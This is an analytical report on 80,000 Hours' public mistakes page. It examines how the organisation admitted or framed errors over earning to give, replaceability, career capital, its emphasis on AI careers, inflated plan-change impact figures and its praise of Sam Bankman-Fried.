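# 80,000 Hours' published mistakes and its advice on jobs at frontier AI companies

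## What 80,000 Hours is and how its mistakes page works

80,000 Hours is a British nonprofit that gives free career advice to people who want their work to do as much good as possible. Its name refers to the length of a typical career, at 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years. The organisation regards the risks of advanced artificial intelligence as the world's most pressing problem, and for years it has recommended and advertised some jobs at the companies that build it. It has published a page of its own mistakes. That page has no entry on those jobs, although the advice drew heavy criticism in 2024.

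Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI models. Older texts call them "leading AI labs". Some of their employees do safety work, which aims to reduce the risk that AI systems cause catastrophic harm. Others do capabilities work, whose main effect is to make AI systems more powerful or to speed up their development. Someone who fears an AI catastrophe and takes a job at one of these companies may lower the risk or add to it, and much of the disagreement is about which jobs have which effect.

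### The organisation and its funding

The founders, Ben Todd and William MacAskill, were about to graduate from Oxford when they gave a lecture in February 2011 on how to choose a career that helps others. According to 80,000 Hours, several listeners changed their plans, and several asked the pair to start an organisation. The entry on 80,000 Hours in the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site, dates the founding to July 2011.

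Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find the best ways of helping others. 80,000 Hours considers itself part of the movement and has been one of the main ways people join it. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours (2025) reported that 59% of respondents to a 2024 survey of effective altruists said it was important in getting them involved, a higher share than for any other factor. Until April 2025 it was legally a project of Effective Ventures, a group that also housed the Centre for Effective Altruism.

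Its writers publish career reviews, which each assess one career path and give a recommendation, and profiles of global problems. Its podcast features long interviews with people who work on those problems. Advisers speak one-on-one with selected applicants, and a headhunting team sends hiring managers lists of candidates. The job board is a public list of vacancies that staff select. In 2024 the website had 6.6 million visits, and advisers received 9,444 applications and held 1,317 calls. Staff posted 5,498 vacancies on the job board that year, and users clicked on them 961,519 times.

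80,000 Hours describes its job board as a list of jobs that either have an impact themselves or build career capital, meaning the skills, connections and credentials that help a person do more good later. Readers therefore cannot tell from a listing alone whether the staff think a job at an AI company is helpful in itself or only good training.

80,000 Hours knew of 142 people who had found jobs or other opportunities through its job board in 2024, and it thought the true number could be up to three times that. It later surveyed 91 employers and learned of about 181 more placements, according to its *Half-year update* for late 2025. Among the 45 employers who gave usable answers, people who came through the board made up about a fifth of the top candidates.

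80,000 Hours measures its effect in plan changes, meaning people who changed their career plans because of it. More than 3,000 people have reported one. Its intended audience is fairly narrow. Its May 2026 strategy describes English-speaking students and professionals, typically aged 18 to 45, who are unusually able and open to thinking impartially about doing good (80,000 Hours, 2026). It reasons that a small share of people account for much of the impact in the most important fields, so reaching them early is worthwhile. This focus also makes bad advice more harmful, since an error can steer those people in the wrong direction.

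80,000 Hours has ranked AI first on its list of problems since 2016, and in early 2025 it turned most of its effort to the subject. In its strategy, it names three dangers in particular: AI systems that seek power for themselves, extreme concentration of power in human hands, and biological threats that AI makes worse. 80,000 Hours says it has helped over 1,000 people move into work on AI risk.

80,000 Hours' largest donor by far is Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. By January 2026, 80,000 Hours had received about £45 million in donations, including more than £20 million from Coefficient Giving, according to its page *Our donors*. The next largest donor, who is anonymous, gave between £1 million and £2 million. Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, according to the encyclopedia article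 *Coefficient Giving*, and older documents use that name.

80,000 Hours accepts no advertising money or corporate sponsorship, which rules out paid listings. It has closer ties to its main funder, Coefficient Giving, whose research it uses and whose vacancies it advertises. The job board's *Coefficient Giving* page displays a disclaimer with those vacancies. One of the funder's co-founders married a co-founder of Anthropic.

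### What is on the mistakes page

The mistakes page grew out of reviews that 80,000 Hours wrote of its own work, every six months at first and later once a year. Staff collected the errors from each review on one page, under that review's name. The oldest heading covers June to November 2012. In the copy of 80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes* stored in April 2026, the newest covers 2021 and 2022, and its first entry concerns Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. A notice at the top described the entries as "a selection of lessons learned from our self-evaluations" and said that the list was not exhaustive and might be updated.

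The page holds 52 entries. They fall roughly into six types:

| Type of entry | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operations, offices, money and forms | 16 | Staff spent hundreds of hours on office searches and three times backed out close to signing a lease |
| Advice and content | 14 | The website ran a favourable interview about multi-level marketing and removed it within an hour of a reader's complaint |
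| Planning and output | 8 | The team switched priorities too often in 2016 |
| Hiring and staffing | 6 | The organisation missed its 2020 target for new staff |
| Impact measurement | 5 | Managers set a target for plan changes in 2017 and dropped it halfway through the year |
| Relations with the effective altruism community | 3 | Quick comments by staff on social media caused controversy |

The count includes each of the seven short items under "smaller mistakes" in the 2018 review as a separate entry, and some items could fit in a neighbouring row. However they are sensibly sorted, advice still makes up only about a quarter of the list, and most of the rest concerns how the organisation ran itself.

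Some of these internal entries are very thorough, so the length of an entry is a poor guide to how much harm the error did. Around 2017, 80,000 Hours added a form to its website inviting people interested in becoming China specialists to "speak to us". Responses went to an outside contractor, who did not reply to people he chose not to advise. About 200 people filled in the form before staff noticed the problem in mid-2020, and some of them probably believed that the main advising service had turned them down. In the entry, 80,000 Hours explained how this had happened, who might have been harmed and what it had changed, and said it had found about five more forms that staff had not monitored carefully.

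The mistakes page has no entry on the recommendation to work at frontier AI companies or on the listing of OpenAI vacancies. Three entries touch on careers in AI. They cover how strongly the organisation seemed to favour the field, how good at computer science a safety researcher has to be, and whether the organisation began writing about AI policy too soon. The job board appears only as a remedy for readers having focused too much on jobs at effective altruist organisations, which led staff to add more jobs elsewhere in 2019.

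A newer copy of 80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes*, stored on 22 August 2026, has the same entries and the same gap. The notice at the top is different. 80,000 Hours now states that it no longer actively maintains the page and last updated it in early 2023. (Somebody did make at least one small edit in 2026, replacing "Open Philanthropy" with "Coefficient Giving" in an entry about 2019.)

The dispute over OpenAI listings began in July 2024, more than a year after staff had stopped adding entries to the mistakes page, so readers can infer little from its absence about how the organisation judges it. Other errors from that time are missing too. In January 2024 the organisation published "An apology for our mistake with the book giveaway", which appears in an index of articles by 80,000 Hours, but the mistakes page has no entry for that error. Readers can infer more from the absence of advice on lab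 jobs that dates from before 2023, because staff were still updating the page then.

The new notice directs readers to the organisation's reviews instead, but these now include less about its mistakes. 80,000 Hours wrote that it had considered not publishing a review of 2023 to mid-2025, and had settled on a minimal version without "opinionated reflections". It acknowledged that this version was more positive in tone than a fuller review would have been, partly because challenges are harder to write about clearly. The review does not mention the dispute over OpenAI listings, which took place during the period it covers. Its section on the job board covers placements, clicks, automation and a new emphasis on AI roles.

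The update for late 2025 has no section on mistakes, but it reports that the job board missed its target for clicks and that weaker applicants had become more common. In May 2026, 80,000 Hours' *Evaluations*, an index of the reviews, still opened by explaining that the organisation shared them "so that others can learn from our mistakes". By September, the corresponding index, *Organisational reviews*, had replaced that explanation with a note about shorter updates every six months.

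### Where the practice came from and what it can show

Such pages follow the model of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that recommends programmes in global health and development. The 2015 version of GiveWell's page listed mistakes, strategies it should have planned differently and lessons learned, going back to overaggressive marketing in December 2007. Other organisations in and around effective altruism also began publishing their mistakes. Sentience Institute, a research group, credits the pages of GiveWell and Animal Charity Evaluators as the inspiration for its own.

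GiveWell has since adopted a rule for choosing which mistakes to list. On its current page, last updated in November 2025, GiveWell says it has tried especially to include mistakes that might lead donors to reconsider giving, and has left out those that mainly hurt its productivity or growth. If 80,000 Hours applied that rule, it would drop most of its entries on office searches, slow hiring and crowded schedules, and much of the remaining list would be errors of advice. GiveWell also updates old entries. In 2018 it first posted an admission that it had failed to publish much of its research, and in November 2025 it added that 22 grant pages remained unpublished more than three months after approval.

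An entry on a page like this is good evidence that the organisation sees a particular act as an error, because the staff chose to publish it despite the drawbacks. It often gives dates and remedies that an outsider could not have found. But the organisation decides what goes on the list, how to describe it and when to stop. A long list may reflect closer scrutiny rather than worse work. The 2018 review supplied ten entries, more than any other, but that does not show that 2018 was the worst year. The list also cannot reveal errors that the staff do not believe they made, and these matter most when critics and the organisation disagree. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Mistakes we've made* includes the sensible advice to look directly at what an organisation has produced as well as at its mistakes page. For 80,000 Hours that means the career reviews, the job listings and the staff's replies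 to critics.

### Four kinds of statement

Organisations can talk about a past decision in ways that sound equally humble and concede very different amounts. Suppose that a career service recommended jobs at a shipping company, and that the company later turned out to have dumped waste at sea. The service might respond in any of these ways:

| Kind of statement | What it concedes | Invented example |
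|---|---|---|
| Plain admission | The organisation names what it did and calls it a mistake in its own voice | "We recommended this company without checking its record, and that was a mistake." |
| Communication error | The view was right, but the organisation let readers misunderstand it | "We only ever meant the engineering jobs, and we should have made that clearer." |
| Defended judgment | The decision was reasonable given what was known, though others disagree | "On the evidence we had, recommending the company was a sound call, though some of our advisers objected." |
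| Revision without admission | The advice or practice changes, and the organisation does not call the earlier version a mistake | "We no longer list jobs at this company." |

These categories are this report's own, not ones 80,000 Hours uses. They are based on what the organisation wrote, so a label does not settle whether it was right. Each category needs a different check. A claimed communication error can be checked against the original text. If the old article recommended every job at the company, the view itself was wrong, and calling it a communication error is too generous. A defended judgment should be judged on what people knew when they made the decision. Condemning it because the company later behaved badly would be outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out.

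Revisions are hardest to interpret when the organisation doesn't admit a mistake. Advice can change because it was bad or because circumstances changed, and readers can't tell which if the organisation gives no reason. 80,000 Hours spent $4.8 million on advertisements and sponsored videos between 2023 and mid-2025. It then decided to cut its marketing budget from about $3 million a year to about $1 million, after an analysis suggested that attracting promising users through advertisements cost more than it wanted. It called the earlier results generally strong and did not call the spending a mistake. The spending may well not have been a mistake, since the analysis came after most of the money had been spent.

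The mistakes page includes defended judgments as well as admissions. In July 2018 a breach at Typeform, a company that hosted some of the organisation's web forms, exposed data about some users. A year earlier, staff had noted that they did not much trust Typeform's security team, but had decided that switching was not worth it. 80,000 Hours lists the episode among its smaller mistakes, yet writes that it does "not think this was a mistake ex ante, but others might disagree". A single entry can also contain both an admission and a defence, so the labels apply to individual statements rather than whole episodes.

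## Advice that readers took too far: earning to give, replaceability, career capital and AI

In several entries about its advice, 80,000 Hours admits a mistake but limits it, saying that its view was sound and readers came away with a cruder version. By December 2017, the staff had noticed this pattern, writing under the heading "People misunderstand our views on career capital" that they had had similar trouble with two earlier ideas, earning to give and replaceability. They thought some misunderstanding was unavoidable when spreading complex ideas to a mass audience, and they wanted to rely more on conversations and long articles.

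This is partly true, since simple claims do spread further than qualified ones. But people can end up with the wrong advice either because they misread what the staff wrote or because they read it correctly and the staff later changed their minds. In an entry from 2014–15 about personal fit, meaning how likely someone is to excel in a job, 80,000 Hours gave both explanations. The staff had come to think that fit mattered more than they originally believed, and by rarely mentioning it they may also have understated what they believed at the time. The early texts help to distinguish between these explanations.

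### Earning to give

80,000 Hours launched in November 2011 with the idea of earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the salary. Its announcement used the words "Become a banker. An ethical banker." (80,000 Hours, 2011). The same day, MacAskill argued in *Banking as an ethical career* (2011), a blog post for Oxford's Uehiro Centre, an ethics institute, that a banker could earn more than £6 million over a career and pay for several charity workers by donating half. If a graduate turned down a charity job, he added, someone else would do it anyway, whereas few other bankers would give the money away. A donor could also fund the best causes, while a charity worker had less choice.

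The team sought press coverage. In a podcast 80,000 Hours recorded in June 2022, Todd told his colleague Rob Wiblin that they had copied the methods of Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income to charity. They planned to use MacAskill's philosophy paper on earning to give as the news story. The paper got him onto the *Today* programme, one of the biggest radio shows in Britain, and the team stayed up all night to build a website in time.

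At an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in August 2014, 80,000 Hours staff found that many attendees, who were supposed to know the group best, saw it mainly as an advocate of earning to give. On its mistakes page, 80,000 Hours wrote that it had let itself become too closely associated with the idea and had put off people who would otherwise have been interested. It also wrote that it had always seen earning to give as one strategy among many, and that it thought a minority of people should pursue it.

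The early record supports the claim that earning to give was one strategy among many. In the first half of the February 2011 lecture that led to the organisation, MacAskill argued for earning to give. Todd spent the second half on research, government policy and advocacy, and later joked that nobody remembered it. MacAskill's launch-day post also mentioned careers in research and careers that bring influence.

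The claim about a minority is less well supported. In a July 2015 article for 80,000 Hours, MacAskill set out to correct the public impression. He asked four members of the team, himself included, what share of altruistic graduates open to any career should aim to earn to give in the long term, and the answers ranged from 10% to 20%. But he also wrote that the misconception persisted partly because the team "used to believe that at least a large proportion of people" should do so. A large proportion can be less than half, so this does not flatly contradict the mistakes page. But someone who read only that page would think the public had misunderstood a view the team had always held, and would not learn of the change MacAskill described.

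The launch material fits MacAskill's account better. A reply in the group's name under his 2011 post on the Uehiro Centre blog said that a typical charity worker would do better to take a high-earning job and pay several people to do the charity work. Other paths, such as politics, could still be better than either. But a graduate with offers from a charity and a bank who chose the bank after reading this would have understood the advice correctly.

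MacAskill wrote in the same 2015 article that the team had led with earning to give "as a marketing strategy". After a discussion on Facebook, he added that he meant they had often used it to illustrate their advice and had not pushed back when journalists wanted to focus on it. He denied that they had set out to mislead anyone and regretted not foreseeing how sticky the idea would be. "Communication error" is the right label for this part of the story. By 2022 Todd had drawn a more concrete lesson, that they could have kept the university talks and skipped the media. The coverage had shaped the public's impression without bringing in many people who were serious about changing careers.

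In the Uehiro Centre's *If you want to do the most good, maybe you shouldn’t work for Wall Street*, a critic welcomed the 2015 correction but was puzzled by the reasons for it. MacAskill had mostly argued that money was no longer so scarce. Effective altruist organisations reported a greater shortage of talent than of funds, and Good Ventures, a foundation with several billion dollars, planned to spend most of it within 30 to 40 years. The critic thought the argument should also have covered the harm that people in finance might do, and suspected that MacAskill left it out because he thought someone else would do the same harm anyway.

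### Replaceability

That thought is the replaceability argument. MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, explained it with an invented graduate called Sophie. As a charity worker in a poor country, she would save ten lives a week. If she turned the job down, the charity would hire someone slightly less efficient, who would save nine, so Sophie would save only one extra life a week by taking it. If she instead took a high-paying job and donated most of her pay, nearly all of the benefit would be due to her, because whoever would otherwise have had that job would probably have kept the money.

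MacAskill then guessed, conservatively in his view, that a typical graduate would make 40 times as much difference by donating as by working for a charity. He assumed that she could fund two workers at charities ten times as cost-effective, and that half the benefit of her own charity work would have happened without her, which gives 2 × 10 × 2. The last factor depends entirely on how much her replacement would achieve. If the replacement would achieve nine-tenths as much as she would, as in Sophie's case, the result is 200, and if nobody would replace her, it is 20.

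The same subtraction applies to harm. Suppose a trading job does ten units of harm a year and pays enough for donations that do five units of good. If the next candidate would have done nine units of harm in the same job, the trader has added only one, and the net effect of taking the job is four units of good.

That conclusion fails if the figure of nine is wrong, and it often will be. Ben Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, pointed out that some firms have no fixed number of posts to fill. The trading company Jane Street, a popular choice for earning to give, hires every qualified person it can find, so if one candidate stays away, it has one fewer employee. (Kuhn did not think Jane Street did anything unethical.) If the trader in the example worked at a firm that hired this way, all ten units of harm would count.

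Most employers fall in between. In the simple economic model that Kuhn used, one more willing worker adds *d* / (*s* + *d*) of a job, where *s* measures how strongly the number of willing workers responds to pay and *d* measures how strongly the number of jobs on offer responds to it. If the two are equal, the extra worker adds half a job. In a comment under Kuhn's post, Todd put the usual range at 0.2 to 0.8 of a job. For the trader, that means between two and eight units of added harm, compared with five units of good from donations. The job could be clearly worth taking or clearly not, and the applicant is unlikely to find out which.

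The candidate who loses out takes another job, displaces someone there, and so on down a chain. In his master's thesis, *Which ethical careers make a difference*, Todd (2012) criticised the one-step subtraction for ignoring this chain, so at least one founder understood early on that the simple version was flawed.

The organisation's public statements were looser. In his launch-day post, MacAskill wrote that if a person decided against charity work, someone else would step in and the benefit "would have happened anyway". Taken literally, this means that the charity worker makes no difference. *The replaceability effect*, an early 80,000 Hours blog post about harmful jobs, asked readers to assume that banking was pretty bad, then argued that an ethical person might still go into it, since plenty of others wanted the job and few of them would give half their pay away. The post added that some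 harm remained, so nobody should take such a job without expecting to do something good with it, and that later posts would consider whether there were things a person should never be party to. A careful reader could reasonably have concluded that a harmful job might be the right choice, but not that harm was irrelevant.

In his 2013 paper, MacAskill went further and defended what he called the Strong Claim, that it is often ethically preferable to donate from a better-paid but "morally controversial" career than from a worse-paid, innocuous one. His examples of controversial work included jobs at petrochemical companies, jobs in the arms industry and speculation on wheat. The paper was his own academic work, but it was closely connected to 80,000 Hours. It had been the news story at the organisation's launch, and according to Todd, MacAskill changed the number of hours in its opening line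 from 70,000 to 80,000 to match the organisation's new name.

MacAskill did exclude "reprehensible" careers, such as those of hit men and drug dealers. On launch day a commenter, Anthony Drinkwater, had pointed out that a philanthropic hit man could give all the same reasons as a philanthropic banker. MacAskill replied with the doctrine of double effect, which allows a person to cause harm as an unintended side effect of pursuing a much greater good, but not as a means to it. A hit man kills in order to be paid, whereas any harm a banker does is a side effect. Drinkwater objected that a drunk driver does not aim at harm either, and MacAskill answered that a drunk driver is not pursuing a greater good. The answer works, but it depends on double effect. Replaceability by itself rules out no job, as the Uehiro Centre's critic also argued in 2015.

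That month Todd published 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*. He still thought the basic argument was right and gave some support to earning to give. But he wrote that the organisation had at times presented a misleadingly simple version, in which a person's direct impact was typically near zero, and had used it as "a partial defence of taking potentially harmful jobs". He pointed out that half of a lot of harm is still a lot of harm. He now used the example of a hit man to argue against that defence, saying that even if a hit man is about to shoot somebody, it is still wrong to shoot the victim first. He worried most about people who had turned down good jobs at nonprofits, including 80,000 Hours itself, because they assumed someone else would do the work. He apologised on behalf of the staff, including for taking so long to correct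 the record.

This admission is franker than the entry on the mistakes page, where 80,000 Hours wrote that it had presented "an overly simple view", that some early content had suggested harmful jobs might be acceptable for their indirect benefits, and that it had not vigorously corrected "the misconception". Todd's undated comment under Kuhn's post is less frank than either. He wrote that 80,000 Hours had never claimed that a person's net direct impact in a harmful career is zero, which is hard to reconcile with his July 2015 apology unless he was distinguishing zero from near zero.

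Calling these views misconceptions is therefore too generous to 80,000 Hours. People who dismissed charity jobs as replaceable had believed what the launch-day post said, and people who thought a harmful job could be justified agreed with a founder's published view. That view later changed too. In *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, MacAskill (2017) held that a career which directly causes significant harm is a mistake in the vast majority of cases, even when the benefits seem greater. This does not strictly reverse the Strong Claim, since a career can be controversial without doing significant direct harm, but it starts from the opposite presumption.

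### Career capital

The career guide encouraged people to build career capital early. In December 2017, 80,000 Hours reported that some of its most engaged users had therefore concentrated on consulting, software engineering and tech entrepreneurship. It thought these were rarely the best start for someone who wanted to work on its top problems, and that most such people should go straight into one of its recommended paths, or perhaps to graduate school. Career capital can be flexible (useful in many fields) or narrow (useful in a few). Consulting provides the flexible kind, which 80,000 Hours had come to think was best mainly for people who were very unsure what to aim for.

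In the entry's heading, the staff attributed the error to readers, but in the text they acknowledged that the guide had put too much emphasis on flexibility. They had also placed consulting and tech entrepreneurship at the top of a published ranking of careers, and both still scored highly in the website's career quiz. Someone who applied to a consulting firm after using the guide, ranking and quiz had not misunderstood the advice. In a July 2015 article for 80,000 Hours, MacAskill had also written that "we often recommend trying consulting after graduation". He meant this for people without a clear long-term plan, but that describes a great many new graduates.

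80,000 Hours had also changed its view. One reason it gave in 2017 was that some of its priority paths seemed to need committed people more urgently than before, which was a stronger reason not to spend years preparing elsewhere. In the 2018 entry, it admitted that it had failed to communicate its views on career capital, "and especially how they have changed". This makes the 2017 heading look worse, because readers could hardly have misunderstood a view that staff had not yet published.

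*The career and the community* (2019) questioned whether the new advice was better and made a case for getting experience elsewhere before taking a direct role. It suggested that a person who did so might be more than ten times as valuable in that role as a new graduate, though the writer was very unsure of the figure.

The correction took too long. In December 2017 the staff promised an article for January 2018 and a rewrite of the guide later that year. They drafted two major articles in 2018 but published neither, because Todd did not have enough time to write. The old guide page stayed up, and people on the EA Forum criticised it, which 80,000 Hours thought was justified. By its 2018 review, 80,000 Hours had added a note to the top of the page, and it wrote that it "should have done this a year earlier".

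Todd had given much the same excuse in 2015, saying he had delayed the correction on replaceability because he wanted to write a full new analysis first. Both times, a short warning would have helped readers in the meantime. 80,000 Hours recognised a wider problem in 2018. It had hundreds of pages of old content and the equivalent of one full-time person for written work. It planned to put an automatic warning on old articles. Staff would have to switch it off for any page they thought was still accurate.

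In the 2022 podcast conversation, Todd said that people associate career capital with the most obvious credentials, which is a better explanation than misunderstanding. He did not have the concept in mind when he chose to run 80,000 Hours after university. He thought it might have drawn him towards finance or a doctorate, where he believed he would have gained less useful experience. On this account, the concept itself leads people towards prestigious employers, however carefully the guide explains it. This matters for later advice too, because career capital became one of the reasons for joining AI companies.

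### How much the organisation favoured AI

An entry from the 2020 review covers the period from about 2017 to 2019. In it, 80,000 Hours wrote that it had given its most engaged readers the impression that it cared about AI to the exclusion of other longtermist priorities, which are problems that matter mainly for their effect on the long-term future. According to a November 2019 EA Forum post that it quoted, 80,000 Hours had a "single, narrow focus" on getting people into AI safety.

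In early 2020 Brenton Mayer, who later became interim chief executive, asked several highly engaged members of the effective altruism community what they thought 80,000 Hours' views on AI careers were, then asked his colleagues for their own views. The community members overestimated how much the staff valued AI careers relative to other longtermist priorities by a factor of 2 to 5. They also thought the staff wanted about twice as large a share of the community's labour to go to AI as the staff did.

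This is the best-supported claim of miscommunication on the page, because the poll compares what people thought the staff believed with what the staff said they believed. The evidence is still weak, because the entry gives neither the number of respondents nor the questions. Mayer also collected the staff's views in early 2020, whereas readers had formed their impression over the previous three years, so some of the gap could be due to staff changing their minds.

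Readers had good reason to think that 80,000 Hours ranked AI first, and they were right. In its notes to the 2018 review, it illustrated its strongest kind of applicant with someone who had become interested in AI safety through the website. Its first example of a highly valuable plan change was a person becoming an AI strategy researcher at OpenAI or at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford. Of the four people it profiled at length in those notes, one had moved into AI governance and another into AI safety research. But the other two had not moved into AI, and the priority paths also included operations management and research into which global problems matter most. Readers who concluded that only AI counted were therefore mistaken, so "communication error" is a mostly fair description.

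The staff chose mild remedies, publishing broader lists of problems and careers and a podcast episode with Ben Garfinkel about concerns over the movement's focus on AI. They avoided a more direct blog post saying that most effective altruists should not work on AI because they feared that readers would overreact. They wrote that an earlier post of that kind, about earning to give, had "created a much stronger meme than we intended".

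Even the mild approach may have gone too far. In July 2022, 80,000 Hours added a note saying that its recent content had probably underemphasised AI, and that it thought AI safety was probably the most pressing problem. It did not explain whether its articles had drifted away from the staff's views or the staff had become more worried about AI. Either would produce a gap between the articles and the staff's views. The organisation's turn towards AI in 2025 does not show what its staff believed in 2019.

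One entry about AI careers concerns a flaw in the advice itself rather than readers' misunderstanding of it. In 2017, advisers were talking to people about becoming AI safety researchers without having properly established how good at computer science they needed to be. In early 2018, key people in the field told staff that a candidate should be able to get into one of roughly the top three doctoral programmes in machine learning in the world. 80,000 Hours settled on the top ten in its career review and wrote that it was still unsure. Some people it had advised in 2017 were following the old recommendation, but it was not confident enough in the new one to suggest that they switch.

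80,000 Hours wrote that it could have avoided this by doing more research before giving the advice. It was somewhat reassured that most of these people were in graduate study in machine learning, which is also good preparation for AI policy, engineering or earning to give. It listed the episode under "smaller mistakes", although a doctorate takes years and the error could have been large for someone who fell short of the new bar. In its notes to the 2018 review, 80,000 Hours reported fewer top plan changes into technical AI research, which it attributed to the stricter recommendation.

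## Inflated impact figures, Sam Bankman-Fried and a biology advising call

80,000 Hours often puts some of the blame for advice that went wrong on how readers understood it. It could not blame readers for three other errors: the inflated impact figures it gave donors, its praise of Sam Bankman-Fried, and something an adviser told one person in a private call. It admits these more directly, though not always completely.

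### The impact figures

80,000 Hours counted a plan change only if the person expected to do more good as a result. Staff then gave each change a rating of 1, 10, 100 or 1,000, according to how much extra good they expected from the organisation's part in it. In its notes to the 2018 review, 80,000 Hours described the ratings and the number of changes it had recorded at each level:

| Rating | Typical example | Number, 2013–2018 |
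|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone pledges a tenth of their income to charity, or switches degree subject to build career capital | 1,986 |
| 10 | Someone starts graduate school with the aim of working on AI safety, or takes a junior job at an effective altruist nonprofit | 133 |
| 100 | Someone moves into a promising post in one of the recommended paths | 20 |
| 1,000 | Similar to a change rated 100, but with about ten times the impact | 1 |

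By the end of 2018, the ratings added up to 5,981 points. About half of those points came from the 21 changes rated 100 or 1,000, so misjudging a few of these could distort the total.

Each rating combined two estimates: how likely the person was to make the change anyway, and how much more good they would do after it. Suppose a move into AI policy is worth 200 points. If the person had a 50% chance of making the move without 80,000 Hours, the organisation gets credit for 100 points, but if the chance was really 75%, it should get only 50. Someone answering a survey question could easily misjudge the chance by that much, which would make the rating twice as high as it should be.

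80,000 Hours also knew that this way of assigning credit could produce odd results, and illustrated this with an invented case. Sally makes a career change worth 50 units of good after one group spends 49 hours helping her and another spends one hour. If she needed both groups, each is responsible for all 50 units, and together they can claim 100. If either group's help would have been enough on its own, neither can claim anything. The organisation wrote that every alternative it had considered also had major drawbacks.

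In its main review for that year, 80,000 Hours (2019) described a Harvard law student who had expected either to become a corporate lawyer and donate much of the salary, or to practise environmental or prison law. An adviser suggested AI policy and made introductions that led to an internship and then a job offer from a research centre in Oxford. The student and the staff agreed that this would probably not have happened otherwise. But the student was already interested in effective altruism, and such people often had other friends and groups who might have pointed them the same way.

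In 2019 Ajeya Cotra, a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, checked some of these stories. She asked people behind some of the top changes in the 2018 review in more detail what they would have done without 80,000 Hours. Some described a significantly smaller role for the organisation than it had claimed. According to 80,000 Hours, Cotra estimated that the 2018 evaluation had overstated the organisation's impact on the changes it tracked by a factor of two.

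Staff then reviewed their old ratings and found that five changes they had rated 100 or more did not meet the new standard. They concluded that they had overestimated how easily they could cause a "trajectory change" (a long-term career shift that would not have happened otherwise), especially among people with existing ties to effective altruism.

Those five cases probably explain only a small part of Cotra's estimate. Removing five changes rated 100 would cut 500 of the 5,981 points, or about 8%. Unless the single change rated 1,000 was one of the five, most of the overstatement must have come from people whom 80,000 Hours did influence, but less than it thought.

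The staff found other faults too. Sometimes they had only brought a change forward, and in those cases they had not properly allowed for what the person would have learned in the meantime. A lawyer who enters AI policy two years early gains two years of work in the field but loses two years of legal experience that might have been useful there. Their estimates of what their own time was worth elsewhere were confused in a way that probably made the organisation look more cost-effective. Most of the faults with a clear direction flattered the organisation. (One that did not was a stricter standard for changes rated 10, which staff thought had made the 2018 count about 20% too low.)

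The overstatement mattered because 80,000 Hours was using these figures to argue for expansion. In its 2018 review, it set out a path to a team of 25. It calculated that every 100 points had taken 0.45 years of core staff time, and thought that a typical change rated 100 was worth at least a year of work on a top problem by someone about as effective as its own staff. On those figures, the benefit was more than twice the staff time spent. If the benefit was half as large, the two were nearly equal.

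A different calculation was much less sensitive to the error. Donors and researchers typically valued getting someone into one of these top roles a few years early at $1 million to $3 million in donations, while 80,000 Hours put its spending at $45,000 per 100 points. Even half of the lower figure, $500,000, is far more than $45,000. But 80,000 Hours said there were significant reasons this method could overstate its impact, and encouraged donors to make their own assessments.

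The admission is about as plain as any on the mistakes page. 80,000 Hours called the error "the most important mistake we found out about in 2019" and wrote that it had been "overly credulous about how easy it is to cause career changes". It named the person who caught the error and published her estimate, but wrote that it felt unsure how big the update should be and did not offer its own correction factor. One item on its list is closer to a communication error, since claims in its case studies had often "seemed more optimistic than we intended".

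80,000 Hours had warned in its 2018 review that there was a reasonable chance the plan changes would turn out to be worth significantly less than it thought, and said it had recently learned of problems with its estimates. Donors who read this could have discounted the figures, but could not have known by how much.

The correction was also slow to reach the public. 80,000 Hours (2020) prepared its next review in November 2019 but held it back until some of its largest donors had replied about funding, so other readers did not see it until April 2020. In a notice now at the top of the 2018 review, the organisation describes that review as out of date and links to newer ones, but does not mention that the impact figures were too high.

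In 2019, staff spent about one person-year replacing the scoring system. They designed one method for quickly rating a wide range of plan changes against set criteria, and a second for investigating the few changes that account for most of the value. For the second, they began a template with questions about what else had influenced the person and what would have happened without 80,000 Hours. They no longer intended to take someone's word that 80,000 Hours had caused a trajectory change. 80,000 Hours acknowledged that the new ratings still required many judgement calls and probably still left out a substantial part of its impact.

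The next year's results suggest that the new method was stricter. Todd (2021), in *80,000 Hours Annual Review*, reported 12 new top plan changes and one that was removed because it no longer qualified after a second look. He lowered his estimate of plan changes per staff member in 2018–2019 by 20% and raised his estimate for 2016–2017. He also wrote that the organisation had probably produced fewer plan changes in either 2018 or 2019 than in 2017, despite a higher budget, and called this disappointing. The improved evaluation was one reason he felt ready to focus on growth again.

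As 80,000 Hours describes them, Cotra's interviews tested only one of the two estimates behind each rating. They could help establish whether 80,000 Hours had caused somebody to move to OpenAI, for example, but not whether the move did any good. 80,000 Hours did list overvaluing certain careers as a risk in its 2018 review. It had also begun to record negative plan changes, in which it had caused someone to do less good or even harm. It had found five by then and thought it had probably missed others. It gave no details in case readers could identify the people involved.

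### Sam Bankman-Fried

Bankman-Fried founded the trading firm Alameda Research in 2017 and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2019. He said he planned to give away most of his wealth. 80,000 Hours presented him as an example of earning to give in a profile on its website, *Sam Bankman-Fried*, and wrote that the strategy was allowing him to have "a pretty staggering impact". According to the profile, he met MacAskill in 2013, just after MacAskill had given a talk on earning to give, and decided that he might do more good by funding several better-qualified people than by doing the work himself.

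In the profile, 80,000 Hours put Bankman-Fried's fortune at $16.2 billion and suggested that it could pay for hundreds of people, perhaps thousands, to work on urgent global problems. The organisation had spent years trying to weaken its association with earning to give, but it ended the profile by recommending the strategy as a great way for many people to have a big impact. It disclosed that Bankman-Fried had donated to 80,000 Hours. It also warned that his wealth was volatile and that he could not sell his stake without lowering its price, but it gave no warning about how he ran his companies.

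80,000 Hours gave Bankman-Fried more attention on its podcast, in an interview recorded in February 2022 and released that April. Wiblin introduced him as the biggest single source of funding committed to effective altruist and longtermist projects (80,000 Hours, 2022). The organisation also recommended his foundation, the FTX Future Fund, as a place to work or apply for money.

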